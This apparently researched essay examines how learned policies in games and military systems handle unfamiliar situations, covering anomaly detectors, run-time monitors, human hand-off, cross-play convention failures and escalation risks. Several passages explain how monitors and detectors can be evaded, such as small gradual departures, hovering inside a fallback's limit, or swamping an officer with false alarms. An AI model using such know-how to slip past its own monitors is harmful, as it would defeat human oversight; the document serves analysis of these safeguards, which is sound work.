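A policy that can't be trusted in unfamiliar situations might still be useful if it could recognise them and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. The policy trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then played levels with the coin elsewhere. A second policy, trained on levels like these, acted as an expert that could briefly take over.

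The researchers first had the policy ask for help whenever it seemed uncertain which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty, such as a low probability for its most likely action, and tested each on 1,000 levels. All five did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the policy mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin in the middle of the level, which was the actual difference from training.

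Next they used a detector trained to recognise unusual observations, either from the raw image or from the numbers inside the policy's network just before its output. Both versions did better than the uncertainty measures, especially the second. But asking the expert for help at random moments also did clearly better than those measures, and about as well as either detector. Random requests probably worked because they brought in the expert early, before the policy had gone wrong.

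To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the changed levels, which a real designer couldn't do. The helper that saw the image called in the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that saw only the policy's internal numbers called in the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without. It had learned to do so near ledges, where an expert's jump was often useful. Both did very well, but the second seemed to have no information about the coin, probably because the policy had never needed to represent it when running to the right had always been enough. If so, no detector that reads only the policy's internal numbers can notice that the coin has moved.

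### How detectors work

Most detectors are therefore separate from the policy. The simplest detectors measure how far an observation is from typical ones. Others learn to predict what normally happens next. On the patrol boat, such a detector would take the boat's latest command and the positions of both vessels, predict where the vessels will be a second later, and raise its anomaly score if they are somewhere else.

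An ensemble is a group of such models trained on different samples of the same data. They tend to agree about situations that were common in training and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as a warning before the next observation arrives. Another design compares what happened with many predictions from an ensemble and uses the error of the closest one as the score. In either case, engineers record scores during normal operation and set a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more real changes but produces more false alarms.

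*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing with nine kinds of fault. When the researchers added noise to the sensors or blanked out readings at random, the best detector caught 95% of the abnormal moments with no false alarms. When the readings were a few steps old, the best detector gave false alarms on 84.6% of normal moments at the same detection rate. Each old reading looks normal by itself. The detector with the lowest average false-alarm rate across all nine faults still had a rate of 37.8%. It was also slow, taking an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal flight.

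In November, the same researchers published a larger comparison, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). It tested fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The main results cover four faults: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in all the readings, and a control that sticks.

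| Detector | What raises the score | False alarms when it catches 95% of abnormal steps | Average steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from typical states | Observation far from the average | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Models predict different next states | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Single next-state model | Prediction is wrong | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Ensemble of next-state models | Even the closest prediction is wrong | 22.0% | 12.5 |
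| The researchers' own detector | Fit of forward and backward predictions is unusual | 12.8% | 11.1 |

The last detector also predicts backwards, from the present state to the previous one, but this added nothing. A forward-only version did as well and was about two steps faster, and the researchers recommend it. The gains came mostly from averaging the score over 20 steps. Comparing the score with normal scores at the same point in the task and taking the commanded action into account also helped.

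Detectors also need less computing than they used to. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) report in *DEEDEE* that a detector based on two simple statistics equals or beats more elaborate ones with roughly a six-hundredth of the computing. A small boat could easily carry one. But the faults in Mittag and colleagues' two comparisons were all failures of sensors, controls or physics, not opponents trying something new.

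### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would have trouble with rare events. Suppose it catches 95% of novel situations and gives a false alarm in 1% of routine ones, and that a patrol boat makes 10,000 routine decisions for every novel one. The routine decisions produce about 100 false alarms. The novel one produces an alarm with probability 0.95. The share of alarms that are real is then

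0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.0094

or slightly under 1%. An officer who checked every alarm would find nothing wrong more than 99 times in 100. With the best false-alarm rate in the table, 12.8%, there would be 1,280 false alarms and about one alarm in 1,350 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

This calculation treats every decision separately, which makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A novel encounter may last for 100 decisions and trigger about 95 alarms in a row, while 100 routine decisions would trigger one. A monitor that waits for a run of alarms can therefore filter out many false ones. But successive observations resemble each other, so false alarms also come in runs, and waiting delays detection. In a test with medium-sized faults, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step added four steps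 to the delay.

How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how often novel situations arise, which the detector doesn't measure. If one decision in ten were novel, as might happen once a rival began trying new tactics, the same detector's alarms would be correct 91% of the time. Officers who had learned to dismiss the alarms in peacetime would then be ignoring them just when they had become reliable. A rival could encourage this habit by doing odd but harmless things for weeks beforehand.

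An alarm also doesn't show whether the situation is dangerous. The robot that moved its limbs at random looked almost as unusual as the adversary but was harmless in sumo.

### New strategies from familiar pieces

An opponent can also avoid looking unusual. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes detection among the established defences against deliberate attacks, but detection works best when an attack pushes the policy into situations it has clearly never met. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proves that if an opponent departs only slightly from its normal behaviour, the range of situations met by the policy under attack also changes only slightly. Even a detector that can see the opponent's private actions may then miss the change.

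A small departure also limits what the opponent can do, unless it is enough to exploit a weakness in the policy. A vessel might approach the patrol boat, wait at 400 metres and leave, then return the next day and wait 50 metres closer. If the simulated captains had approached to every distance between 100 and 400 metres, each encounter would be familiar to the policy. Only the order of the encounters would reveal the strategy, so a detector that scores one moment at a time, or even the last 20 steps, would miss it.

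A detector could look at longer sequences of moves, but almost all of them would look new because training covers only a tiny share. If an opponent has ten kinds of move, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five moves and ten billion of ten. Go programs constantly face this problem, because nearly every game soon reaches a board that no one has seen before. A useful detector has to pick out the differences that matter, which is much of what the policy itself failed to learn.

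### Monitors and fallback controllers

A run-time monitor is a separate system that watches a policy in use and can override it or hand control to a fallback. Mittag and colleagues, in their first comparison, list this as one purpose of detection, since a system that detects that it is outside its competence could defer to someone else or revert to a safe controller. The fallback is usually much simpler than the policy, so that engineers can analyse it thoroughly. On the patrol boat, it might be a rule to turn away from the other vessel and slow down.

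The monitor can check whether the fallback could still work, without having to detect that the situation is new. Suppose the boat needs eight seconds to turn clear of another vessel, and each is heading toward the other at 10 metres a second. They would cover 160 metres in that time, so the monitor must take over while they are still more than 160 metres apart. A rule based on distance and speed would do this no matter how strangely the other vessel had behaved until then. Flight tests of learned policies use comparable safeguards.

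A monitor that waits for a novelty alarm has less margin. With an 11-step delay and one assessment a second, the boats would close from 400 metres apart to 180, leaving one second to spare. With ten assessments a second, they would close only 22 metres during the delay. However, the 11 steps are simulated and don't translate directly into seconds at sea. The figure also comes from a detector set to raise an alarm on about 5% of normal steps, and a stricter threshold would delay the alarm further.

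The distance rule works only if the boat can turn, which a rope around the propellers would prevent. An opponent who discovers the limit can also hover just inside it and keep the fallback in control instead of the learned policy. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early worked like a monitor that blocks one bad action, and it also gave a later adversary something to exploit.

Monitors suit dangers that someone can define in advance, such as two ships getting too close. For a policy that recommends how to respond to a blockade, there is no equivalent of a safe distance and no simple fallback controller that everyone would accept as harmless.

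### Handing control to a person

The remaining option is to hand the decision to a human. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate learning problem, in which a policy must decide when to act alone and when to yield control to an expert whose time is costly. In the paper's setting, the policy has no contact with the expert during training and must also cope with changes in its surroundings.

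The experts in such experiments have advantages that a duty officer lacks. The expert in CoinRun had trained on the changed levels and could supply a good action at once, even for a single step. An officer who gets an alarm from a patrol boat must first work out what the boat has detected, what it has been doing and why it raised the alarm. The officer may never have seen such an event either.

In the head-on approach, the boats meet after 20 seconds, and the turn takes eight. That leaves 12 seconds for the detector to react, the message to arrive, the officer to understand it and the order to get back. The boat must also do something while it waits, so handing the decision to an officer still requires a safe default. Slowing down gives the officer more time, whereas holding course leaves little to decide by the time the officer answers.

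Asking earlier would help, as the random requests in CoinRun did, but it means asking more often. If a boat raised 100 false alarms in every 10,000 decisions and each took a minute to check, those alarms would take up an hour and forty minutes of an officer's time. An officer supervising twenty boats would face 2,000 false alarms over the same number of decisions per boat. An opponent could try to overwhelm that officer by having several vessels behave oddly at once.

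## What happens when rivals trained apart share an interest in avoiding war?

Go and poker are zero-sum, but a military crisis is mixed-motive. Two navies may both want a strait, yet each may prefer losing it to fighting a war over it. Whether they avoid war depends partly on whether each can tell the other's restraint from preparations to attack.

Go and poker are therefore an imperfect guide, because an unexpected move has different consequences when the two sides share an interest. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two small games in which a program chooses left or right and a person then does the same. In the first game, which is zero-sum, the program assumes the person will make the most damaging reply, so it picks the side that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, the program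 gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same score. The program assumes the person will cooperate, so it picks the side with the best possible result, 8 points. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1 point, the worst possible outcome.

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium a player has learned, because none of them loses on average to any opponent. It does matter when the sides share an interest, such as avoiding a collision. Suppose patrol boats in one fleet learn to swerve left when they meet head-on, and those in another fleet learn to swerve right. Each fleet is in equilibrium, because no boat gains by changing alone, but a boat from one fleet would collide with a boat from the other. Neither fleet could discover this danger by practising against itself.

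Researchers have studied mixed-motive games less systematically than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones, according to *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026). Much of the evidence therefore comes from cooperative games, which leave out the conflict of interest but show clearly how signaling fails.

### Pairing policies that have never met

A convention, as *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines it, is a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough, once known, for them to coordinate. Swerving left is a convention, and so is speaking English. Cross-play tests whether conventions match by pairing policies from separate training runs. If π₁ and π₂ are the policies that one run produced for the two seats of a game, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are those from another run, then

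cross-play(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

where J is the average score of a pair. The self-play score of the first run is J(π₁, π₂). A large gap between self-play and cross-play means that the policies do much worse with strangers than with their training partners.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who cannot talk each choose one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever, except for one lever that gives only 0.9. Players trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine full-value levers and score 1 point every time. Two players trained separately this way match about one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one a stranger could pick out from the rules alone, but self-play never chooses it.

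Hu and colleagues then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and learns about their own from a limited number of hints about colour or number. The players try to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points, and the game ends after three mistakes. The researchers trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs with three random starting points each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another.

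In one pairing, the first agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard the first card", but its partner took it to mean "play the second card". Both agents had met that hint constantly in training, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar moves would probably not have flagged it.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels whatever the rules treat as interchangeable. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so the two players see them under different random labels in each training game. A code that depends on one particular colour then fails during training, and the policy has to find signals that work under any labelling. Cross-play scores rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while self-play scores hardly changed. With an extra training task, predicting which cards are playable, the cross-play score reached 22.07. Some private codes remained, such as one agent's use of any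 colour hint to mean "play the fifth card".

Twenty people from a board-game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and ran out of lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. This self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with other runs of its own method, so its score with similarly trained agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

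### Collisions in a kitchen

The video game Overcooked is closer to the patrol boats because its players have to move around each other. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. Carroll and colleagues trained one kind of agent by self-play, a second in a varied population of agents, and a third with a model of human play built by imitating about sixteen recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people recruited online each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model did better than the other two kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

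In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The third agent tended to adapt to the person's route when it carried onions, but kept to the shorter path when it carried a plate. Carroll and colleagues present these as informal observations, and suspect that people's ability to adapt made the self-play agents look better than they had in simulation. Collisions in the kitchen do little harm, so a person can go through several while working out what the agent will do.

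Much of this trouble came from unfamiliar positions rather than clashing conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen and collected positions that arose when the agents played one another. They then started training games from those positions. Each agent still practised only with itself, so the agents could not develop a shared code. In the hardest kitchen, the average cross-play score rose from 59 to 140, and in another it rose from 138 to 193, almost equal to the self-play score.

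Gessler and colleagues then built new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. Self-play agents developed private signals, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest of these kitchens, they scored 154 points with themselves and −55 in cross-play with separately trained agents, because wrong deliveries lose points. Starting from varied positions raised the cross-play score only to −17. Other-Play reached 4, and an agent trained with a pool of partners reached 46, though it scored only 64 in self-play. No method closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores across the new kitchens.

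This suggests that broader simulation may help a military policy handle awkward positions and odd timing, but probably won't teach it what a rival means by a signal that simulated rivals never use.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy adds rivalry to the problem. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. In the no-press version the players can't talk, so they have to propose and accept alliances through their moves. One player's unit can support another's attack, but the two orders must match exactly.

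*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. In a two-player version, where there is nobody to ally with, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top players. In the seven-player version, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. A draw divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each player holds, and seven equal players would average 14.3%.

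| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second training run of DORA | 7.5% |
| Second run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

In the middle rows, each run of DORA scored far below an equal share when it played against six copies of the other. If one run had simply been stronger, it should have done well. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs had probably settled into different equilibria. For example, two allies may need to agree which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works, but only if both allies follow the same one.

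Playing one agent against six copies of another is a harsh test, because the six copies already share conventions. In a crisis between two states, neither side faces such a majority. DORA's success in two-player games doesn't settle the question either, because that version of the game is zero-sum.

### How far have researchers solved the problem?

The clearest improvement in Diplomacy came from human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a successor, Diplodocus, with an adjusted score:

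adjusted score = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected score of policy π, τ is a policy that imitates people, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. With a large λ the policy plays much like a person, and with a small λ it mostly pursues points. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values and chooses its own moves with a small one, so it plays to win while expecting the others to mostly follow human habits.

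The researchers tested four agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Diplodocus was competitive with experts, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it is better than the best people.

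Off-belief learning is a solution for Hanabi that needs no human games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes it as first training a policy to interpret earlier moves only by their literal content, then letting later versions infer a little more from them. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human-like partners from 101,096 recorded two-player games, then compared off-belief learning with other methods by having each agent play 1,000 games with these partners.

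| Agent playing with the human-like partners | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with a model of human play from 1,858 games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Human-like agents among themselves | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the human-like agents' own average. Other-Play's median is five points higher than its mean. Because a game with three mistakes scores zero, this gap suggests that most of its games went fairly well and a minority failed completely. In a crisis, those failures would matter more than the typical result.

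Rivals that write their own software may still end up with policies that cooperate well if they agree on a training method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied the technical details of Other-Play in 22 ways and kept the 11 versions that produced competent players of a cooperative game. Policies from different versions scored 4.85 when they played together, compared with 4.89 for policies from the same version. All the versions used Other-Play, however, so rival navies would have to agree on the method and trust each other to use it.

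In other work, agents settle on a signal during play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes agents that read each other's attention and converge on the same choice. Both agents have to be built for this, and a warship's crew would usually rather hide what its sensors are watching.

Most of these methods assume that the partners want the same thing. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) points out that a shared reward removes the tension that makes cooperation difficult, and that researchers mostly use mixed-motive games to test agents and seldom to train them. In one encouraging result, from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to cooperate when they trained against a varied pool of opponents, but ended in mutual defection when they trained only against one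 other learner. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, many crises have no single obvious cooperative outcome.

### A hypothetical stand-off

A signal of restraint works only if the other side responds to it differently from a threat. A policy learns how to respond by training against simulated opponents. If none of them used the signal, or if they used it before attacking, training gives the policy no basis for treating it as restraint.

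The following stand-off is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risk. A northern and a southern state both claim a shoal. A learned policy controls the northern state's armed patrol boat, and the southern state has sent a frigate. After a day of circling, the southern government decides to withdraw the frigate. The frigate stops, turns its side to the patrol boat and drifts with its gun pointing away, which is how southern captains signal a withdrawal.

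No simulated captain in the northern training ever did this. The nearest thing in training was an ordinary broadside turn, which brings more of a ship's weapons to bear, and 90 of every 100 such turns preceded an attack. The boat observes the frigate's distance, bearing and speed, but not where its gun points. Suppose that firing first costs the northern state 20 points if the frigate is about to attack and 100 if it is leaving, because that starts a war. Holding fire costs 60 if the frigate attacks and nothing if it leaves. With p as the chance of an attack,

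average cost of firing = 20p + 100(1 − p)

average cost of holding fire = 60p

Firing has the lower expected loss when p, the chance of an attack, is above about 0.71. If the policy treats the drifting frigate as if it were turning broadside, it acts as though p were 0.9 and fires, because the expected loss is then 28 for firing and 54 for holding fire. If the real chance of an attack is 0.1, the expected loss is 92 for firing and 6 for holding fire.

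The policy might instead respond to the fact that the frigate has stopped. If all stationary vessels in the simulator were harmless, the boat would carry on with its patrol. That happens to be a good response to a withdrawal. But if the frigate had stopped to land troops on the shoal, the boat would be under-reacting, and the southern government might conclude that the northern one had accepted the landing.

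A third possibility is that the simulated captains slowed down only when they were losing, so the policy learned to press forward whenever a captain slowed down. In that case, the boat closes to 500 metres. If the frigate also runs a learned policy, and only attackers advanced on drifting ships in its own simulator, the frigate may fire, even though neither government wanted a fight and the southern one had already decided to leave.

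The risk of a misreading also grows with the number of signals. If the two sides exchange 20 signals and each has an independent 5% chance of being misread, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Most misreadings would probably do little harm, but one at the wrong moment could be enough to start a war.

Navies can reduce this risk in ways that the card games and no-press Diplomacy deliberately leave out. Crews can talk by radio, and governments can talk directly. The international collision regulations already require two vessels meeting head-on to turn to starboard. Such a rule serves the same purpose as an agreed training method if the designers build it into the policy and the simulator. The rule doesn't cover a ship that drifts to show that it is leaving.

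### When the signals are clear but the sides disagree

Suppose both policies read every manoeuvre correctly. The northern designers taught theirs that whoever reached the shoal first may stay, and the southern designers taught theirs that both sides should leave together. Either rule would prevent a war if both sides followed it, but each favours a different side. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement. They show that learning methods that usually produce cooperation fail when the players prefer different cooperative outcomes.

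Stastny and colleagues find that learning to follow more than one norm gives policies opportunities to resolve the disagreement. If the northern policy accepts any reasonable norm the other side insists on, it will rarely end up in a fight, but the southern side can always insist on the norm it prefers. If the northern policy refuses, it is harder to exploit but more likely to fight. Low exploitability, an advantage in Go, can therefore make a crisis more dangerous.

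### Three routes from failure to escalation

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how technical failures could interact with strategic pressure and describes three routes to escalation.

In accidental escalation, an offensive operation that uses AI, or interferes with an opponent's AI, causes a failure that its planners neither intended nor foresaw, and the effects spread. The games give good evidence that such failures can happen, since their designers did not foresee most of the failures. They offer no evidence about how a failure would spread through a military command.

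Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders act intentionally but misunderstand the situation. CSET describes this happening when systems that are insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to the problem give decision-makers bad information. The cross-play experiments bear most directly on this kind of escalation. If the patrol boat's system advised an officer instead of firing by itself, its mistaken estimate that the frigate was about to attack would be this kind of bad information. The experiments don't show how often an officer would believe it.

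Deliberate escalation could begin in a less obvious way, when a government discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems and no longer knows whether important forces will work or survive. If war already looks close, its leaders may choose to act first. The Go attacks make the worry reasonable, because an opponent with a copy of a policy can search privately for a flaw, and the owner can't know what the search found. No game experiment has tested whether leaders would respond this way.

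CSET sees a dilemma behind all three. Decision-makers turn to AI to reduce uncertainty about the battlefield and their adversaries' intentions, but AI adds uncertainty about its own failures. CSET warns that making a system more robust tends to reduce its performance, as happened to KataGo after nine rounds of defence. Its recommendations include using AI for narrow questions, involving senior decision-makers in testing, and leaving people to interpret an adversary's intent, so an officer would decide how to interpret the drifting frigate.

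### Could a machine be steadier than a frightened officer?

That officer may be exhausted and afraid. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf during a skirmish with gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. A learned policy would not have misread its instruments out of fear. It behaves the same way in the fortieth hour of a stand-off as in the first, and its designers can test it in millions of simulated encounters before deploying it.

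The northern state would also lose only a machine if an uncrewed boat were attacked. Suppose this means that holding fire under attack loses 10 points instead of 60. Firing first would then lose more points than holding fire even if an attack were certain (20 against 10), so the boat would never fire first, however badly it misread the frigate. This is probably the strongest argument for learned systems in a crisis, though it depends on the low value of the boat and would apply equally to a simple hand-written rule. Stastny and colleagues' trade-off also applies, because a rival who knows that the boats never fire first can surround them or tow them away.

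The games partly support the optimistic case. Diplodocus cooperated well enough for experts to want it as an ally, and in some kitchens people scored higher with Carroll and colleagues' best agent than with another person. But these players were calm volunteers with little at stake, and none of the experiments compared a policy with frightened commanders. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) reports that militaries are adopting AI for efficiency and accuracy, neither of which is the same as judging another side's intentions.

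Steadiness also helps only if the response is right. Frightened crews make different mistakes, so one captain may hold fire where another would shoot. But if a whole fleet runs the same policy and it misclassifies a drifting frigate as an attacker, every ship will make that mistake.

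## What have tests of military systems shown, and what do the rules require?

If a fleet's policy had learned to fire on drifting frigates, testers would find out only if they included a drifting frigate in a trial. A successful trial therefore means little unless we know what the opponent was free to do, what the policy could observe, who could overrule it, and whether anyone was trying to make it fail. Air combat has the longest public record of trials, but these details have become harder to find as the trials have moved closer to real war.

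### From a simulated dogfight to a real one

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew a simulated F-16 fighter in close-range dogfights with guns only. The programs first fought opponents that the organisers had built, then one another. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset and won 5–0.

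The pilot could fly any manoeuvre the simulated aircraft allowed, but he had no missiles and no wingman. The program received his exact position and speed throughout, which no real sensor provides. It often attacked in head-on passes, which human pilots avoid in practice because of the risk of collision, a risk that needed no safeguard in a simulator. The pilot changed tactics in the last fight and survived longer, which suggests that a longer match might have been closer. He had five fights, whereas Pelrine, the Go expert, needed more than 20 attempts to make one of the newer attacks on KataGo work, even with an adversary's games to study. Nobody could train an opponent against a finished program at any stage of the contest.

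DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 whose computers can imitate the handling of other planes. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A, under an agent's control, fought a human-flown F-16 over California, starting with defensive set-ups and working up to nose-to-nose passes within about 600 metres. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft did not yet carry a radar, so the opponent presumably shared its position with the agent over a data link.

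The human opponent had to respect the safety rules of practice combat, so the agent never faced anyone willing to risk a collision. Officials also declined to disclose who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 flights, so they were still repairing the system and nobody had a fixed policy to search for flaws. DARPA (2026) credits these flights with proving that an AI agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight. That is fair, and getting from a simulator to a crewed opponent in three years was an achievement. But the flights did not show whether the agent would beat a pilot who was trying to exploit it.

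In July 2026 DARPA announced that an agent was flying a more ordinary F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had fitted the jet with a kit that connects to its flight controls and sensors without altering its core software. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. DARPA described no opponent and no attempt to exploit the agent, and the flights seem to have been mainly a test of the kit. DARPA will use the converted F-16s in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, where it plans to test several agents in fights between groups of aircraft. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it in the confusion of war.

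### Beyond visual range

AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and the next step is combat beyond it. (CCA stands for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme for uncrewed planes that fly alongside crewed fighters.) At that distance pilots fire missiles at opponents they can't see. An agent has to rely on its radar and data links, and opponents have much more scope to hide, jam or mislead. Training with perfect information, as in 2020, would prepare an agent poorly for this.

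Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, published in November 2026, reports that the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E, an operational fighter, with its own agents in control in combat scenarios beyond visual range. The agents had trained in simulation for millions of flight hours. The article describes the capability as "validated under real flight conditions" and says safety and control were built into development from the outset. It doesn't identify the opponent, what the agents could observe, or which safeguards were used in flight, and it mentions no attempt to exploit the agents.

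An earlier series of Gripen flights had a clearer set-up. In May and June 2025 Saab flew Centaur, an agent built by the German company Helsing, with a safety pilot aboard. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. The engineers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes withheld the information that a command post would normally supply. These were sensible changes, similar to the random variation that helped the catamaran cope with an unbalanced load, but an enemy pilot would choose different ones from those the engineers tested.

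### A new aircraft and the same opponent

Simulation studies can report more because fewer of their details are secret. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) trained a policy to fight one-on-one with missiles in a simulated F-16, then tested it without further training on four aircraft it had never flown. The policy chooses how much to change heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire. A conventional flight controller, with settings for each type of aircraft, turns those changes into throttle and control-surface movements. Each figure below is the share of 960 fights won.

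| Who flew | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the F-16, each aircraft with its own controller settings | 52.8% | 47.4% | 22.0% | 80.1% | 32.5% |
| Same policy, F-16 settings in every aircraft | 53.1% | 24.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Policy trained on all five, own settings | 65.9% | 52.9% | 33.5% | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 31.9% | 3.8% | 11.4% | 44.3% | 8.8% |

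The policy trained on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its fights in the four unseen aircraft, not far below its result in the F-16. It did much better in the F-22 than in the F-16, probably because of the aircraft itself, since the hand-written rules also did best in the F-22. When the conventional layer beneath the policy kept its F-16 settings in every aircraft, the average in the four unseen aircraft fell to 13.2%, and the F-22 went from winning four fights in five to winning none. Most of the adaptation therefore came from that layer, which engineers had adjusted for a change they knew about.

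Training on all five aircraft improved the results even in the F-16, from 52.8% to 65.9%, so the policy seems to have learned something generally useful from practice with several aircraft. Only the experiment's totals survive, and Sun and Tan present it as a check on their simulator rather than a comparison of training methods. The simulator leaves out jamming, weather and hiding behind terrain.

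The F-16 policy's opponent followed the same fixed rules in every fight, which is the larger gap in the evidence on how the policy handles surprise. Gavin and Bronz's drone pursuers went from catching most evaders to catching almost none when only the opponent changed. Anyone with Sun and Tan's simulator could run the same test on the F-16 policy by freezing it and training an adversary against it.

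### People against a machine

None of these trials gave people much time to work out how the machine fights, but the Marine Corps is now offering four months. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that selected Marines and other military staff will play online wargames against an AI-controlled enemy, with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The AI comes from Strategy Robot, the company of Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown. *Wired* reported in 2019 that the company had a US Army contract worth up to $10 million. According to the Marine Corps announcement, the system uses computational game theory, the family of methods behind the poker programs, and adjusts its plans during the game instead of following a script.

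Play was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it is too early for results. One promising feature of the format is that the top performers win prizes, which gives players a reason to look for weak spots. Over four months they may notice habits in the AI's play, as the poker professionals did with Libratus's bet sizes. Players can also question a review tool, built on a large language model, about their own games. If they share what they learn, the Marine Corps will get something close to a proper search for exploits.

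However, players can only do what the wargame software allows, so the tournament can't show how the AI would respond to something like the rope. The final score will also be hard to interpret on its own, because a few players who win most of their games with one odd manoeuvre would be more worrying than many players who each win now and then, even if the totals were the same.

The announced purpose is to give people a highly trained opponent to practise against, which is a low-stakes use. If the AI has a hole in its play, the immediate result is a lost game. Less obviously, officers who learn to beat this AI may pick up tricks that work against no other opponent. Similarly, the Go adversary beat KataGo almost every time but played like a beginner against people.

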